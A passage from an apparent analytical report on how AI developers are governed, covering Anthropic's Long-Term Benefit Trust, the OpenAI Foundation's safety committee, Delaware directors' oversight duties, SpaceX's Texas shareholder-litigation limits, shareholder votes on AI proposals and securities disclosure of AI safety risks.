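The fourth director may well side with the trust, because the founders cannot appoint that person on their own and someone who is hard to remove is freer to vote against them. Anthropic also has a safety and risk committee, whose members are Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. SpaceX planned no such committee when it listed. The trustees also advise Anthropic's board and management on reducing the risks of AI, as the company said when it appointed a new trustee in January 2026, but the value of that advice depends on how much the company tells them.

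### Who can change or abolish the trust

From the start, Anthropic's lawyers and advisers let a large enough majority of shareholders change the arrangement without the trustees' consent. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) describes this as one of three ways to amend it. The designers saw this as protection for investors if the trustees behaved badly, but investors could also use it if they disliked a trustee's reasonable objection to a profitable model.

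The risk of shareholders overriding the trust depended on how large a majority they needed and who held the shares. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, by ailabwatch, examined the company's pre-listing charter, which allowed an override with 85 per cent of the general voting power, excluding the trust's own shares. The charter also allowed one with 75 per cent of most of the voting preferred shares, the kind venture investors usually hold, if other conditions were met. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* criticised Anthropic for leaving outsiders unable to tell how easily shareholders could override the trust. The criticism of the disclosure was fair, though an 85 per cent threshold is hard to reach if the founders object.

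With the listing, the founders and employees together can now overrule the trust, according to the blogger thezvi in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. Employees vote through Class E shares, whose voting power depends almost entirely on how many of their own shares employees have pledged to charity. An early report on the plan, Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026), called these votes a tie-breaker on some corporate issues. Amazon and Google hold non-voting shares, so they cannot help overrule the trust unless the law gives them a vote.

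This arrangement seems a good defence against outside investors but a weak one against the company's own leaders. It works well if the greatest danger is that shareholders will push Anthropic to take risks its founders would rather avoid, but less well if the founders come to believe that a risk is necessary, perhaps because a competitor is ahead. Employees could refuse to join the founders in overruling the trust, and people who have pledged their shares to charity have less to gain personally from a high share price. But many employees joined because they trusted the founders' judgement about AI.

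The founders would lose their power if fewer than three of them remained eligible members of Founder LLC for 90 days in a row. That would start a 450-day transition, and Anthropic would then cancel the Class F and Class E shares without paying for them. The trust would keep its right to appoint directors, while ordinary shareholders would take over the founders' votes. The board would also split into three groups serving staggered three-year terms, so a hostile buyer could not replace all the directors at once.

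Thezvi expects the trust to run Anthropic at that point, but thinks it looks like a body for good governance rather than AI safety. Trustees with no shares have no financial reason to approve a dangerous model, but they still have to recognise one. If the Class T share disappeared, directors would still have to follow the provisions on Anthropic's public benefit purpose. Those provisions let them put safety first, but leave them considerable freedom to decide what the public benefit requires.

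### The OpenAI Foundation

OpenAI began as a nonprofit and later created a for-profit subsidiary to raise money. In December 2024 it proposed that the nonprofit give up control of the technology in exchange for billions of dollars to spend on charity. According to Understanding AI's *There may only be two people who can stop OpenAI's for-profit pivot*, the attorneys general of California and Delaware were more serious obstacles than Elon Musk's lawsuit, because they clearly had the right to sue over the nonprofit's assets and Musk might not.

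OpenAI conceded in May 2025 that the nonprofit would stay in control, with the power to appoint and remove the business's directors. Dorff and Whitmer (2025), in *OpenAI Must Remain Accountable to the Public and its Charitable Purpose*, argued that this was not enough. The business was to become a public benefit corporation, and Delaware law lets such a corporation's directors choose profit over its stated purpose, whoever appointed them. Dorff and Whitmer wanted a charter that put the mission first and an independent party to enforce it.

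The final settlement, in October 2025, met part of the first demand. It left the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, with about 26 per cent of the business and Microsoft with about 27 per cent. The Foundation elects and removes the directors of the business whatever the size of its stake. Under commitments to the two attorneys general, those directors must consider only the mission when deciding questions of safety and security. On other questions, they can weigh the mission against profit.

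The Foundation also has a Safety and Security Committee, which can require OpenAI to make a model safer or halt its release, even if the model is within the company's own risk thresholds. Anthropic's trustees have no comparable power. The committee's chair is Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. He can attend meetings of the business's board but does not sit on it.

When the restructuring took effect, Altman and every other member of the Foundation's board except Kolter were also directors of the business. The Foundation could remove the business's directors, but to do so its board would have had to vote most of its own members off the business's board. OpenAI agreed that within a year at least two Foundation directors would not sit on the business's board. That is an improvement, but two directors would still be a minority of the Foundation's board.

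The attorneys general are the most unusual part of the arrangement. OpenAI made its commitments to public officials who do not work for it, own its shares or depend on its computers, so it cannot drop those commitments as easily as Google disbanded a review panel. But attorneys general are elected or appointed politicians with many other duties and few AI specialists. They are much better placed to notice if OpenAI abolishes the safety committee than if the committee approves a model it should have stopped.

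### When staff follow the owner

A body with full legal authority to stop a developer can still fail to do so if the owner controls the computers and pay, and the staff side with the owner. OpenAI came close to this situation in November 2023, although Microsoft was its largest investor rather than its parent.

On 17 November the nonprofit's board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. The directors were within their rights. They had no duty to increase profits for shareholders, and no investor could vote them out. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* recounts that Altman was chief executive again within five days, after pressure from Microsoft, venture capitalists and OpenAI's employees. Most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board.

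Microsoft brought this about without needing a vote, by offering Altman a new research group and OpenAI's employees jobs alongside him. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to accept, which would have left the board in control of a company with hardly any staff. Many of them held equity in OpenAI, which was worth over $80 billion but might be worth very little if everyone left. OpenAI already ran on Microsoft's computers, and Microsoft had a licence to its technology, so the same people could have resumed much of the same work at Microsoft.

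This was not a clean test of a safety body, however. The board had not ordered OpenAI to stop training or withdraw a model, and WilmerHale, the law firm that reviewed the episode for OpenAI, concluded that the dismissal did not arise from concerns about product safety. The directors also explained little in public, so employees, with their savings at stake, had to choose between a leader they knew and an accusation they could not assess. They might have behaved differently if the board had shown them alarming test results and asked only for a three-month delay.

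That is one reason to prefer a power to halt releases, like the one OpenAI's safety committee now has. Halting a single release hurts employees much less than losing their chief executive, and the committee can give a technical reason that researchers can check. A long halt would be harder to sustain, because employees would see their shares lose value and competitors catch up, and the committee would need them to believe that the danger was real.

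During the week in 2023 when OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive and then had to reverse the decision, Anthropic's customers and investors asked whether the same thing could happen at Anthropic. Brian Israel, its general counsel, told them it could not. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who had spoken with Anthropic as it designed its trust, told TheWrap that she thought it could. Israel was right that Anthropic's trustees cannot abruptly dismiss the chief executive. But that is because they have less power than OpenAI's board had, which does not make them more likely to win a confrontation. Anthropic's employees could help the founders overrule the trust by voting, whereas OpenAI's employees had to threaten to resign to reverse their board's decision.

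Google DeepMind's councils would be in an even weaker position. Google owns the models and the computers and employs everyone on both sides of a dispute, so it would not have to lure staff away as Microsoft did. It could overrule a council and carry on. Musk could do the same at SpaceX.

Employees can also push a company towards restraint. In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a contract to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon, and some resigned. Google decided not to renew the contract and published AI principles that ruled out AI for weapons. The pressure came from employees Google would have struggled to replace, not from an ethics board, and it lasted only as long as enough of them were willing to leave over the issue.

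## Directors' duty to watch over safety, and who can enforce it

Directors who ignore a serious danger inside their company can be personally liable for what it costs the company, even if a controlling shareholder chose them and is happy to keep them. Their duty of oversight requires them to set up a system for monitoring the company's central risks and to act on the warnings that reach them. Delaware's courts developed the duty, and it binds the directors of companies incorporated there, which include Alphabet and Anthropic. In 2024 SpaceX moved its incorporation to Texas, where its shareholders would find a similar claim much harder to bring.

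### How Delaware's courts built the duty

Caremark International was a health-care company that paid about $250 million after prosecutors accused it of illegally rewarding doctors for referring patients. Shareholders sued the directors for letting this happen. In 1996 Delaware's Court of Chancery, which hears company disputes, approved a settlement that cost the directors nothing. But its chancellor, William Allen, wrote that directors must try in good faith to ensure that the company has a reporting system that can bring such problems to their attention. Lawyers still call suits accusing directors of failing in this duty Caremark claims.

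In *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), the Delaware Supreme Court adopted Allen's rule and held that directors breach their duty if they make no real attempt to set up a reporting system, or if they have one and consciously fail to monitor it, for instance by ignoring its warnings. The case concerned AmSouth, a bank that had paid $50 million in fines and penalties because its staff failed to report suspicious transactions. Its directors won because they had set up a reasonable system and had no warning that it was failing.

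Both kinds of breach require bad faith, meaning that the directors knew they were neglecting their job. The court also placed the duty under directors' loyalty to the company rather than their duty to take care. The D&O Diary's *AI Governance Is a Fiduciary Duty* (2026) explains that this matters to directors' own finances because Delaware companies routinely use their charters to exempt directors from damages for carelessness, but cannot legally do so for disloyalty.

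The duty became more demanding with *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019). Blue Bell Creameries, which made ice cream and little else, sold products contaminated with listeria, and three people died. Its managers had food-safety procedures and government inspectors visited its plants, but the board had no committee for food safety, no regular time to discuss it, and no rule requiring managers to report problems to the board. The Delaware Supreme Court let the suit against the directors go ahead. Food safety was "mission critical" for Blue Bell, so the directors needed their own way of monitoring it and could not leave it to management.

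In 2021 the Court of Chancery applied the same reasoning to Boeing, after two crashes of its 737 MAX killed 346 people. The shareholders alleged that no board committee had been responsible for aircraft safety and that the directors had treated the first crash mainly as a public relations problem. The court allowed the claim to proceed, and it settled for $237.5 million.

The court extended the duty to officers in 2023, in a case about McDonald's former head of human resources. Officers must watch for problems within their own areas and report serious ones upwards. University of Oxford Faculty of Law (2026) describes this extension as still debated. The extension could matter a good deal for AI divisions, which have no directors of their own. A division head who counts as an officer of the parent might breach the duty by hiding alarming test results from the parent's board.

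### Why most claims fail

Delaware judges have often called an oversight claim "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" on which to win, according to Sidley's *Board’s Good-Faith Oversight of “Mission Critical” Risks Insulates Directors from “Caremark” Claim* (2022). One reason is that the claim belongs to the company, and the board normally decides whether the company sues. A shareholder can sue on the company's behalf, in a derivative suit, only after asking the board to act or showing that too many directors are compromised to decide fairly.

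The shareholder must also plead specific facts suggesting bad faith before they can question witnesses. Those facts usually come from board minutes, which Delaware shareholders can demand if they have a proper reason. The Blue Bell minutes helped the shareholder because they contained so little about food safety. A board that regularly records a discussion of safety is much harder to sue, even if the discussion was poor.

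Sidley counted five claims that survived a motion to dismiss in the three years from 2019, which led some lawyers to wonder whether the courts had relaxed the standard. A second Boeing case suggests it remains strict. In January 2024 a door plug, a type of panel, blew out of a Boeing aircraft above Portland, Oregon. Shareholders alleged the company's leaders had ignored dozens of warnings. On 13 August 2026 the court dismissed the claim because the board had robust reporting mechanisms and had used its judgement about how to respond, according to Skadden's *Delaware Court of Chancery Dismisses Caremark Board Oversight Claim Against Boeing* (2026).

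The two Boeing cases show fairly clearly that the duty gives directors a strong reason to set up a safety committee and ask for regular reports. The duty does much less to make them respond well, because a board that reads a warning and chooses an inadequate remedy has probably still acted in good faith.

Shareholders brought an $8 billion claim against Meta's directors over the company's handling of Facebook users' data, and it went to trial on 16 July 2025. Yehonatan Shiman, writing on CLS Blue Sky Blog in September 2026, called this perhaps the first trial of an oversight claim involving a director of a listed company. The parties settled on the second day. A settlement can still impose a real consequence, but this one spared Mark Zuckerberg from explaining his decisions under oath in open court.

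### Whether AI safety is mission critical

By mid-May 2026, no Delaware court had decided an oversight claim based on AI risk (Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis, 2026, *How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims*). Lawyers are therefore arguing by analogy from oversight cases involving ice cream and aircraft.

The comparison is easiest for a company such as Anthropic, which depends on its models much as Blue Bell depended on ice cream. A model that helped someone carry out a lethal attack could bring lawsuits, a ban and the loss of most customers. Akerman's *Operational AI Washing* argues that boards cannot remain passive about risks central to how a company operates or generates value. Matera's *Corporate Oversight in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) similarly treats AI as critical once a company's core operations or legal compliance depend on it.

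The main counterargument is that food and aviation safety already had detailed legal rules, so directors who ignored safety were also ignoring the company's legal obligations, whereas AI has far fewer such rules. Akin's *Does AI Care About Caremark?* notes that securities law gives audit committees a baseline, such as a charter and independent members, and that directors who meet it can feel reasonably safe. AI regulation is fragmented and gives directors no equivalent baseline.

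The SolarWinds case supports this objection. Hackers had used SolarWinds' software to break into its customers' networks, including those of several American government agencies. Shareholders alleged that the board had not discussed cybersecurity for more than two years. In 2022 the Court of Chancery accepted that cybersecurity was mission critical for the company but still dismissed the claim. The directors had not knowingly let the company break a law, and the court considered the weak reporting a failure but not bad faith.

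A claim about AI would therefore depend heavily on whether the model did something illegal. If directors knew that Grok was producing sexualised images of real children and did nothing, shareholders could point to laws that plainly forbid such images. It would be much harder to sue over the lawful release of a model that had done badly on tests of whether it helps people make weapons, although that might be the more dangerous decision. This gap should narrow as laws begin to require safety testing.

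Matera argues that AI changes the evidence in these cases but not the standard. Directors have to make a sustained effort to find out how managers test and supervise a model, and to react if the monitoring itself seems to be failing, but they don't have to understand how the model works internally. For directors of an AI developer, it would then be a warning sign if a model kept passing its internal tests while regulators and outside researchers kept finding serious faults.

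But the opacity of the models also helps directors. Bongiorno and colleagues note that it is often difficult to tell why a model behaved as it did, which makes it harder to monitor the model before an incident and to investigate afterwards. A director could honestly say that nobody had predicted a particular failure. This would often be a good defence, because directors breach the duty only if they consciously neglect it.

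### When AI is one business among several

If shareholders sue the parent's directors, a court will presumably ask what is critical to the parent. SpaceX's directors would struggle to describe AI as a minor part of the business, because xAI made up a fifth of the combined group's value at the February merger. Rocket safety is also critical to SpaceX, but the Delaware cases don't limit a company to one critical risk.

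A better argument for Alphabet's directors would be that a central business can carry risks that are small for the company. AI is central to Alphabet's plans, and data centres were a major reason its capital spending rose by 74 per cent in 2025, to $91.4 billion. But a $1 billion fine over a Gemini release would be about a quarter of one per cent of Alphabet's 2025 revenue, whereas the listeria outbreak nearly ruined Blue Bell. The same harm to the public might therefore count as a critical risk for an independent developer but a tolerable expense for a large parent.

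Applying this reasoning to a model capable of killing many people would be strange, and a court might well refuse to. Even if the court refused, Alphabet's board could point to its new Risk and Compliance Committee. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026), an analysis of the company's filings, reports that this committee met once in the last months of 2025, while the Audit Committee met 13 times over the year. Quartr's *Meta Platforms (META) Proxy filing summary* (2026) reports that Meta's board also created a risk and strategy committee in 2025. A committee that meets and receives reports on AI would probably defeat a claim that the board had no oversight system, so shareholders would have to prove that the directors ignored specific warnings.

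Akin advises that boards need a view of AI risk across the whole enterprise, and that a patchwork of controls lower down is not enough. Getting that view is harder at a conglomerate, where a safety researcher's concern may pass through several layers of management before it reaches a director. Any manager along the way may decide in good faith that it is not important enough to pass on. The directors would then have received no warning, and shareholders would have no claim against them for ignoring one.

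A separate subsidiary does not solve this problem. Its managers may owe it duties of their own, but a wholly owned subsidiary has only one shareholder. If the managers of xAI's holding company neglected Grok's safety, the shareholder entitled to complain would be SpaceX, which chose them.

### Why harm to the public counts only indirectly

Even a successful oversight claim would not compensate the people an AI model had injured. The directors owe the duty to the company, so the damages go to the company and cover its losses. Suppose a model causes $10 billion of harm to the public and the developer pays $100 million in fines and settlements. Shareholders can sue the directors over the $100 million. The remaining harm counts only if it also causes the company a loss, perhaps through lost customers.

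Illegality is the main exception. Delaware directors may not knowingly make the company break the law, even when the expected profit exceeds the expected fine. Robert Rhee, in an October 2026 article on CLS Blue Sky Blog, lists knowing violation of the law as a form of bad faith separate from failed oversight. But if a release is legal and the company could expect to profit after paying for any damage, the duty of oversight gives directors little reason to stop it.

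Public benefit corporations such as Anthropic soften this a little. Delaware lets shareholders of a listed one sue over how its directors balance profit against the public purpose if together they hold at least 2 per cent of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. A few concerned investors could realistically meet that threshold, but the members of the public whom the purpose is meant to protect cannot sue.

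### What SpaceX's shareholders can do under Texas law

Texas rewrote much of its company law in 2025 to attract businesses from Delaware. SpaceX told investors in its June filing that, under the new law, a court must presume that directors and officers acted in good faith, on an informed basis, in the company's interests and in obedience to the law. This presumption is called the business judgment rule, and courts elsewhere also apply some form of it. To hold a director or officer liable, a shareholder must rebut at least one part of the presumption and prove that the breach involved fraud, intentional misconduct, a knowing violation of the law or an act beyond the company's legal powers.

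It is unclear whether a claim like the one against Blue Bell's directors could succeed in Texas courts under this standard. Those directors had not defrauded anyone, and shareholders essentially complained that they had never checked on safety. SpaceX's directors could argue that failing to ask about Grok is not intentional misconduct. A shareholder could reply that it becomes intentional once directors know about a serious danger and decide not to find out more.

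Few shareholders could meet SpaceX's requirements for bringing a derivative suit. Its bylaws require a shareholder or group to own at least 3 per cent of its shares when the suit starts and for as long as it continues. At the offer price, SpaceX was worth about $1.77 trillion, so 3 per cent was about $53 billion. Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX Maps Texas Strategy to Dodge Securities Class Actions* gave a lower figure of $37 billion because it used the $1.25 trillion valuation from the February merger.

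Deminor's *How SpaceX’s IPO Locks the Courthouse Door on Shareholders* quotes a coalition of pension fund officials who thought it likely that only Musk could meet the requirement. Deminor has an interest in the question because it funds shareholder lawsuits. The officials were nearly right, but SpaceX's own figures suggest that at least one other holder could meet it. Antonio Gracias's funds held roughly 3.8 per cent of the company, though he sits on the board he would be suing.

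Google might also qualify. It and the asset manager Fidelity together bought nearly 10 per cent of SpaceX in 2015, though later share issues have diluted both stakes. A large index-fund manager could reach 3 per cent as insiders sell and more shares become available. But index-fund managers rarely sue the companies they invest in, and Google competes with Grok.

Ordinary investors would have to combine their holdings to reach the $53 billion threshold. That is about 70 per cent of the $75 billion of shares that SpaceX sold in its main offering, so most of the buyers would have had to join the same suit. CalPERS, the largest American public pension fund, would need to put close to a tenth of its assets into SpaceX to qualify alone. A group of large pension funds and asset managers could in theory reach the threshold, but each would have to hold far more SpaceX stock than a cautious fund would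 normally want.

### The rules on where and how to sue

Under the bylaws, a shareholder who does qualify must take disputes with SpaceX or its directors to the Texas Business Court in Houston. If a court refuses in a final ruling to send a case there, the case goes to private arbitration under the rules of the International Chamber of Commerce, with federal and state courts in Houston as further fallbacks. Shareholders also give up any right to a jury.

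They also cannot bring class actions, in which one investor sues for everyone in the same position, although SpaceX may ask to combine cases. The ban matters most for claims over misleading filings, because a derivative suit already seeks a single recovery for the company. Consumer Finance Monitor's *SpaceX Becomes the First Major IPO Issuer* (2026) explains that SpaceX was the first major company to use a September 2025 policy under which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American markets regulator, accommodates companies that require shareholders to arbitrate.

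Arbitration could reduce what outsiders learn about AI safety, even if a shareholder wins. A trial can make test results and emails public, while arbitration is normally private. Lowndes' *What SpaceX's Record IPO Means for Shareholder Disputes* says the bylaws also apply demanding federal pleading rules in state court and arbitration, an approach it calls novel and legally untested.

According to Governance Intelligence's *Shareholder advocacy group challenges SpaceX governance*, an alliance that includes Americans for Financial Reform and the Consumer Federation of America called SpaceX's governance provisions "dangerous and unprecedented" and accused the company of shielding itself from public accountability.

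Texas defends its 3 per cent rule as protecting companies from people who own very few shares and sue over ordinary business decisions. The first important test of the rule fits that description fairly well. Vladimir Gusinsky, who owned 100 of Southwest Airlines' roughly 491 million shares, objected to its decision to stop carrying bags free and in April 2025 demanded that the board act. Southwest adopted the 3 per cent threshold soon afterwards, and Gusinsky sued in July, as Jones Day's *Federal Court Upholds Texas's Stock Ownership Threshold for Shareholder Derivative Claims* (2026) recounts.

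He argued that Southwest could not apply the new rule to a dispute that had already begun, and that the law violated the Texas constitution's guarantee of open courts. On 17 March 2026 a federal judge in Texas dismissed the case, according to Gibson Dunn's *Federal Court Enforces Texas SB 29 To Bar Derivative Suits* (2026). The judge held that the threshold applied because a demand letter is not a lawsuit. The decision helps SpaceX, but it does not bind Texas state courts, and SpaceX warned investors that others might challenge such thresholds again.

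Requiring shareholders to hold a minimum stake before they can sue seems reasonable after a case like Gusinsky's. But 3 per cent of Southwest was about 15 million shares, which a group of institutions could assemble. A fixed percentage protects directors more as a company grows, so it protects them most at the companies whose mistakes can do the most damage. A threshold in dollars, like the one for public benefit corporations in Delaware, would stop most frivolous suits without giving directors of larger companies more protection.

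### Shareholder proposals at SpaceX

Shareholders who cannot sue can normally submit a proposal to the annual meeting, such as a request for a report on how the board oversees AI. These proposals are usually advisory. Federal rules allow an investor to submit one after holding at least $25,000 of shares for one year or at least $2,000 for three years.

SpaceX's bylaws require anyone making a shareholder proposal to hold 3 per cent of the voting shares for at least six months before the meeting and until it ends. The proposer must also solicit the holders of at least 67 per cent of the votes. Musk has about 82 per cent, so the proposer must solicit him and need not solicit anyone else to meet this second condition. SpaceX acknowledged that the rules might make proposals "impracticable" in some cases. Nobody has tested the underlying Texas provision in court, though SpaceX expects a challenge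 eventually.

### How shareholders have voted on AI oversight

Such proposals do reach a vote at the other large AI companies, but most investors have rejected them. Glass Lewis' *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026) found that AI proposals at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta averaged 7.6 per cent support in 2026, down from 9.8 per cent in 2025 and 21.4 per cent in 2024.

Founders' votes lower these figures at Alphabet and Meta. Neither company publishes results by share class, but analysts can estimate outside support by assuming that insiders opposed every shareholder proposal and excluding their votes. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* excludes all the ten-vote Class B shares, including a few the founders don't own. Mr. CorpGov's *Meta AGM Results* excludes only Zuckerberg's votes. The Microsoft results come from the company's *2025 Final Proxy Voting Results*.

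| Company and year | Proposal | Support | Estimate without insiders' votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet, 2026 | Add AI oversight to the Audit Committee's charter | 3.7% | 11.5% |
| Alphabet, 2026 | Report on AI-generated misinformation | 9.3% | 28.6% |
| Alphabet, 2026 | Report on oversight of data used for AI | 12.2% | 37.6% |
| Alphabet, 2025 | Report on oversight of data used for AI | 12.3% | No estimate |
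| Meta, 2026 | Report on oversight of data used for AI | 10.2% | 32.9% |
| Meta, 2026 | Board oversight of a data-protection assessment for chatbots | 6.6% | 21.3% |
| Meta, 2025 | Report on oversight of data used for AI | 9.9% | No estimate |
| Amazon, 2026 | Create an AI advisory council focused on workers | 0.001% | No controlling founder |
| Amazon, 2026 | Report on how AI and data centres affect climate targets | 18.4% | No controlling founder |
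| Amazon, 2025 | Report on how AI and data centres affect climate targets | 20.1% | No controlling founder |
| Microsoft, 2025 | Report on oversight of data used for AI | 13.4% | No controlling founder |
| Microsoft, 2025 | Report on censorship risks in generative AI | 0.7% | No controlling founder |

The estimates for Alphabet are probably a little high, because they assume that every Class B holder voted. If turnout had been the same in both voting classes, about 9 per cent of outside votes would have supported having the Audit Committee oversee AI. Either way, the proposal would have failed by a wide margin without the founders' votes.

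Outside shareholders were willing to oppose the founders on other subjects. Estimated by the same method, their support for giving every share one vote was 96 per cent at Alphabet and 85 per cent at Meta. Founder control therefore explains why both companies still have dual-class shares, but not why the AI proposals failed. This weakens the suggestion that ordinary shareholders would demand much more caution if they had the votes.

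Glass Lewis suggests, more charitably, that investors may want directors to oversee AI but hesitate to tell a board how to do it unless the proposer has identified a clear problem and a sensible remedy. Some may also have worried that Alphabet's Audit Committee already had too much to do. Alphabet's board could also point to its new risk committee, which made the proposal look less necessary.

The votes are only indirect evidence of what investors think about dangerous releases, because none of the proposals in the table was specifically about whether a company should delay a model that failed tests for severe risks. The most popular of these proposals at Alphabet and Meta came from the National Legal and Policy Center, a conservative group, and concerned the improper use of data to train AI.

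Shareholder support has fallen sharply at Microsoft even though it has no controlling founder. An earlier proposal on AI data received 36.2 per cent of the vote, according to PRI's *Report on AI Data Sourcing Accountability*, compared with 13.4 per cent in 2025. The company's next annual meeting is on 8 December 2026. None of the four shareholder proposals listed in AktienCheck's *Microsoft Aktie* (2026) is specifically about board oversight of AI.

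One shareholder proposal comes close, asking Microsoft to assess whether its checks can detect customers, such as armed forces, using its AI and cloud services to violate human rights. A similar proposal got 26 per cent of the vote in 2025. The new proposal's backers hold more than $300 million of Microsoft shares, up from $80 million, according to Investor Advocates for Social Justice's *Ineffective, Inadequate, and Improper* (2026). A stake of that size would be well short of what SpaceX requires to put a proposal on the ballot.

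Such votes may become rarer elsewhere. Reuters' *Microsoft to keep shareholder proposal rights through 2027* (2026) reported that in September 2026 the SEC's chair, Paul Atkins, proposed ending the agency's oversight of shareholder proposals and leaving the matter to the states. Microsoft has agreed to keep the existing ownership thresholds for one more year. If the SEC adopts the change, a company's choice of where to incorporate could determine whether small shareholders can raise AI safety at its annual meeting.

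## What a listed parent must tell investors about AI safety

SpaceX's shareholders can rarely sue its directors or put a proposal on the ballot, so they depend heavily on the documents the company has to file. American securities law requires a listed company to tell investors certain facts that could affect the value of their shares. It doesn't require the company to explain how dangerous its AI models are, unless the danger could cost shareholders money.

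### Investor disclosure and safety disclosure

Investor disclosure covers revenue, debts, lawsuits and risks to the business. Safety disclosure covers what a model can do, how the developer tested it, what the tests found and who approved its release. The two overlap when a model's behaviour costs the company money, as happened when Grok's sexualised images led to lawsuits.

Disclosure to investors and disclosure for safety differ most over near misses. Suppose a developer discovers before release that a model gives real help to someone making a biological weapon, and spends two months fixing the fault. Governments and other developers would want to know, because other models might have the same fault. For investors, the delay would mean two months of lost sales, which a large parent company might not need to disclose.

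### When a fact is material

Securities law mostly concerns material facts. The US Supreme Court held in 1976 that a fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder would consider it important. The fact must significantly change the "total mix" of information available, so something everyone already knows is not material.

This test is harder to apply to an event that may never happen. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), the company Basic had publicly denied three times that it was in merger talks when it was, and the merger went ahead. Shareholders who had sold after the first denial complained that they had missed the higher price. The court said the importance of an uncertain event depends on its probability and its magnitude.

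A 2 per cent chance of losing $50 billion is an expected loss of $1 billion, the same as a certain loss of $1 billion. The court did not say how large an expected loss must be to count as material, so the calculation is only a rough guide. It also works poorly for the most severe AI risks, because nobody has a reliable estimate of how likely a particular model is to help cause a catastrophe. An executive who honestly thinks the chance is negligible could conclude that there is nothing to disclose.

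The court added that magnitude must be judged "in light of the totality of the company activity". For an AI developer inside a larger company, this means the activity of the whole group, so a fault in Grok may matter much less to SpaceX's investors than it would have mattered to xAI's.

A listed company doesn't have to disclose every material fact. In 2024 the Supreme Court held in *Macquarie v. Moab Partners* that investors can use the main anti-fraud rule to sue over an omission only if it makes something the company did say misleading. Listed companies must still cover certain subjects in their annual and quarterly reports, and the SEC can act against them if they don't.

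### Liability for a misleading prospectus

The law is stricter when a company sells shares to the public. Under the Securities Act of 1933, buyers can sue if the registration statement, the filing that contains the prospectus, misstated a material fact or left out one it had to include. They don't have to prove that anyone meant to deceive them. The company can reduce what it owes by showing that the shares fell for another reason, but it is liable even if it made an honest mistake.

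Directors and underwriting banks are liable too, unless they can show that they investigated with reasonable care. The version SpaceX filed on 1 June named 23 banks, all of which therefore had reason to scrutinise it. The SEC reviews such filings but does not vouch for them, and the cover of SpaceX's filing warned that claiming otherwise would be a crime.

This rule comes closer to safety accountability than any other that applies to SpaceX's directors, because it specifies who is responsible and lets outsiders sue them. But the directors are liable for the accuracy of the prospectus, not for the safety of Grok, so a company that accurately disclosed a reckless release policy would have met its duty to investors.

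SpaceX's ban on class actions also makes the liability less threatening. Its shares closed at $125.33 on 4 August, according to Axios' *SpaceX tops revenue expectations in first earnings report after IPO* (2026). An investor who bought 100 shares at the offer price of $135 was down $967, and all buyers in the main offering were together down about $5.4 billion. Nobody has shown that a misleading statement caused these losses. But if one had, a lawyer would lose money on an individual claim for $967, and would gladly take a class action for the full $5.4 billion.

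The ban could backfire. Lawyers cited in Law360's *SpaceX May Not Escape Shareholder Suits' Orbit So Easily* said SpaceX's framework was certain to face a court challenge and could leave the company with an impractical number of separate arbitrations. Thousands of small claims might cost more to defend than a single large one.

### How the size of the group changes the answer

In 2025 SpaceX's AI segment made an operating loss of about $6.4 billion on revenue of about $3.2 billion. The loss was about twice the segment's revenue but about a third of the group's, which was about $18.7 billion. These figures include X as well as Grok, but they still show how a developer's loss looks smaller when its accounts become part of a larger company's.

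| Loss from a safety failure | Share of the AI segment's 2025 revenue | Share of SpaceX's 2025 revenue |
|---|---|---|
| $160 million | 5% | 0.9% |
| $530 million | 17% | 2.8% |
| $935 million | 29% | 5% |
| $3.2 billion | 100% | 17% |

Accountants often treat an error of less than 5 per cent as probably immaterial. They usually measure it against profit, but SpaceX's AI business makes a loss, so revenue is more convenient here. By this rough standard, a $160 million loss would reach the threshold for xAI alone, while the group could lose almost six times as much before reaching it.

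The 5 per cent figure is only a starting point, and in 1999 the SEC's staff warned companies not to rely on it alone. They said a small error can be material if it hides something unlawful, or if it concerns a segment the company has presented as important to its future. Their guidance was about errors in accounts, but courts have used similar reasoning for other disclosures.

SpaceX has presented AI as important. Axios reported that its shares had been under scrutiny as investors waited for Musk to deliver advances in AI. If a serious incident halved the $250 billion value that the merger put on xAI, the loss of $125 billion would be about 7 per cent of what SpaceX was worth at the offer price. It would be very hard to call that loss immaterial, though a modest fine over the same incident might still be too small to be material.

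SpaceX's AI segment brought in a third of the group's $7.81 billion of revenue in the second quarter of 2026, up from about a sixth in 2025. Trouble with Grok is therefore more likely to be material now than when SpaceX bought xAI, although some of the growth may have come from renting out data centres rather than from Grok.

Some fines also grow with the group, and SpaceX warned investors that regulators increasingly base them on global revenue. Under European data protection law, the maximum for the most serious breaches is 4 per cent of a business's worldwide turnover. On 2025 figures, that would be about $130 million for the AI segment alone, or $750 million for all of SpaceX if regulators treated the group as one business. Such a fine would therefore be no less material after xAI joined a larger company.

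A case against Alphabet suggests that a failure in a small product can be material to a large parent. In 2018 Google found a bug in Google+, its unsuccessful social network, that had exposed users' private data. Alphabet then told investors in two quarterly reports that its risk factors had not materially changed. A federal appeals court allowed a shareholder suit over those statements to proceed in 2021, and Alphabet later settled it for $350 million. The suit concerned trust in how Google handles data, which matters to its whole business. Shareholders could similarly argue that a failure in a Gemini model was material if Google had put the model into its search engine, email and phones. They would find it harder to connect a fault in Grok to SpaceX's rockets.

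### The money set aside for lawsuits

SpaceX had set aside $530 million for potential litigation losses as of December 2025, according to *SpaceX Listed Grok's 'Spicy' Mode as a Risk in Its IPO Filing*. Some of that could relate to complaints about Grok's sexualised images. In its first quarterly report as a listed company, SpaceX reported a lower figure, $354 million, according to MLex's *SpaceX, xAI disclose $354 million in accruals for probable litigation losses* (2026).

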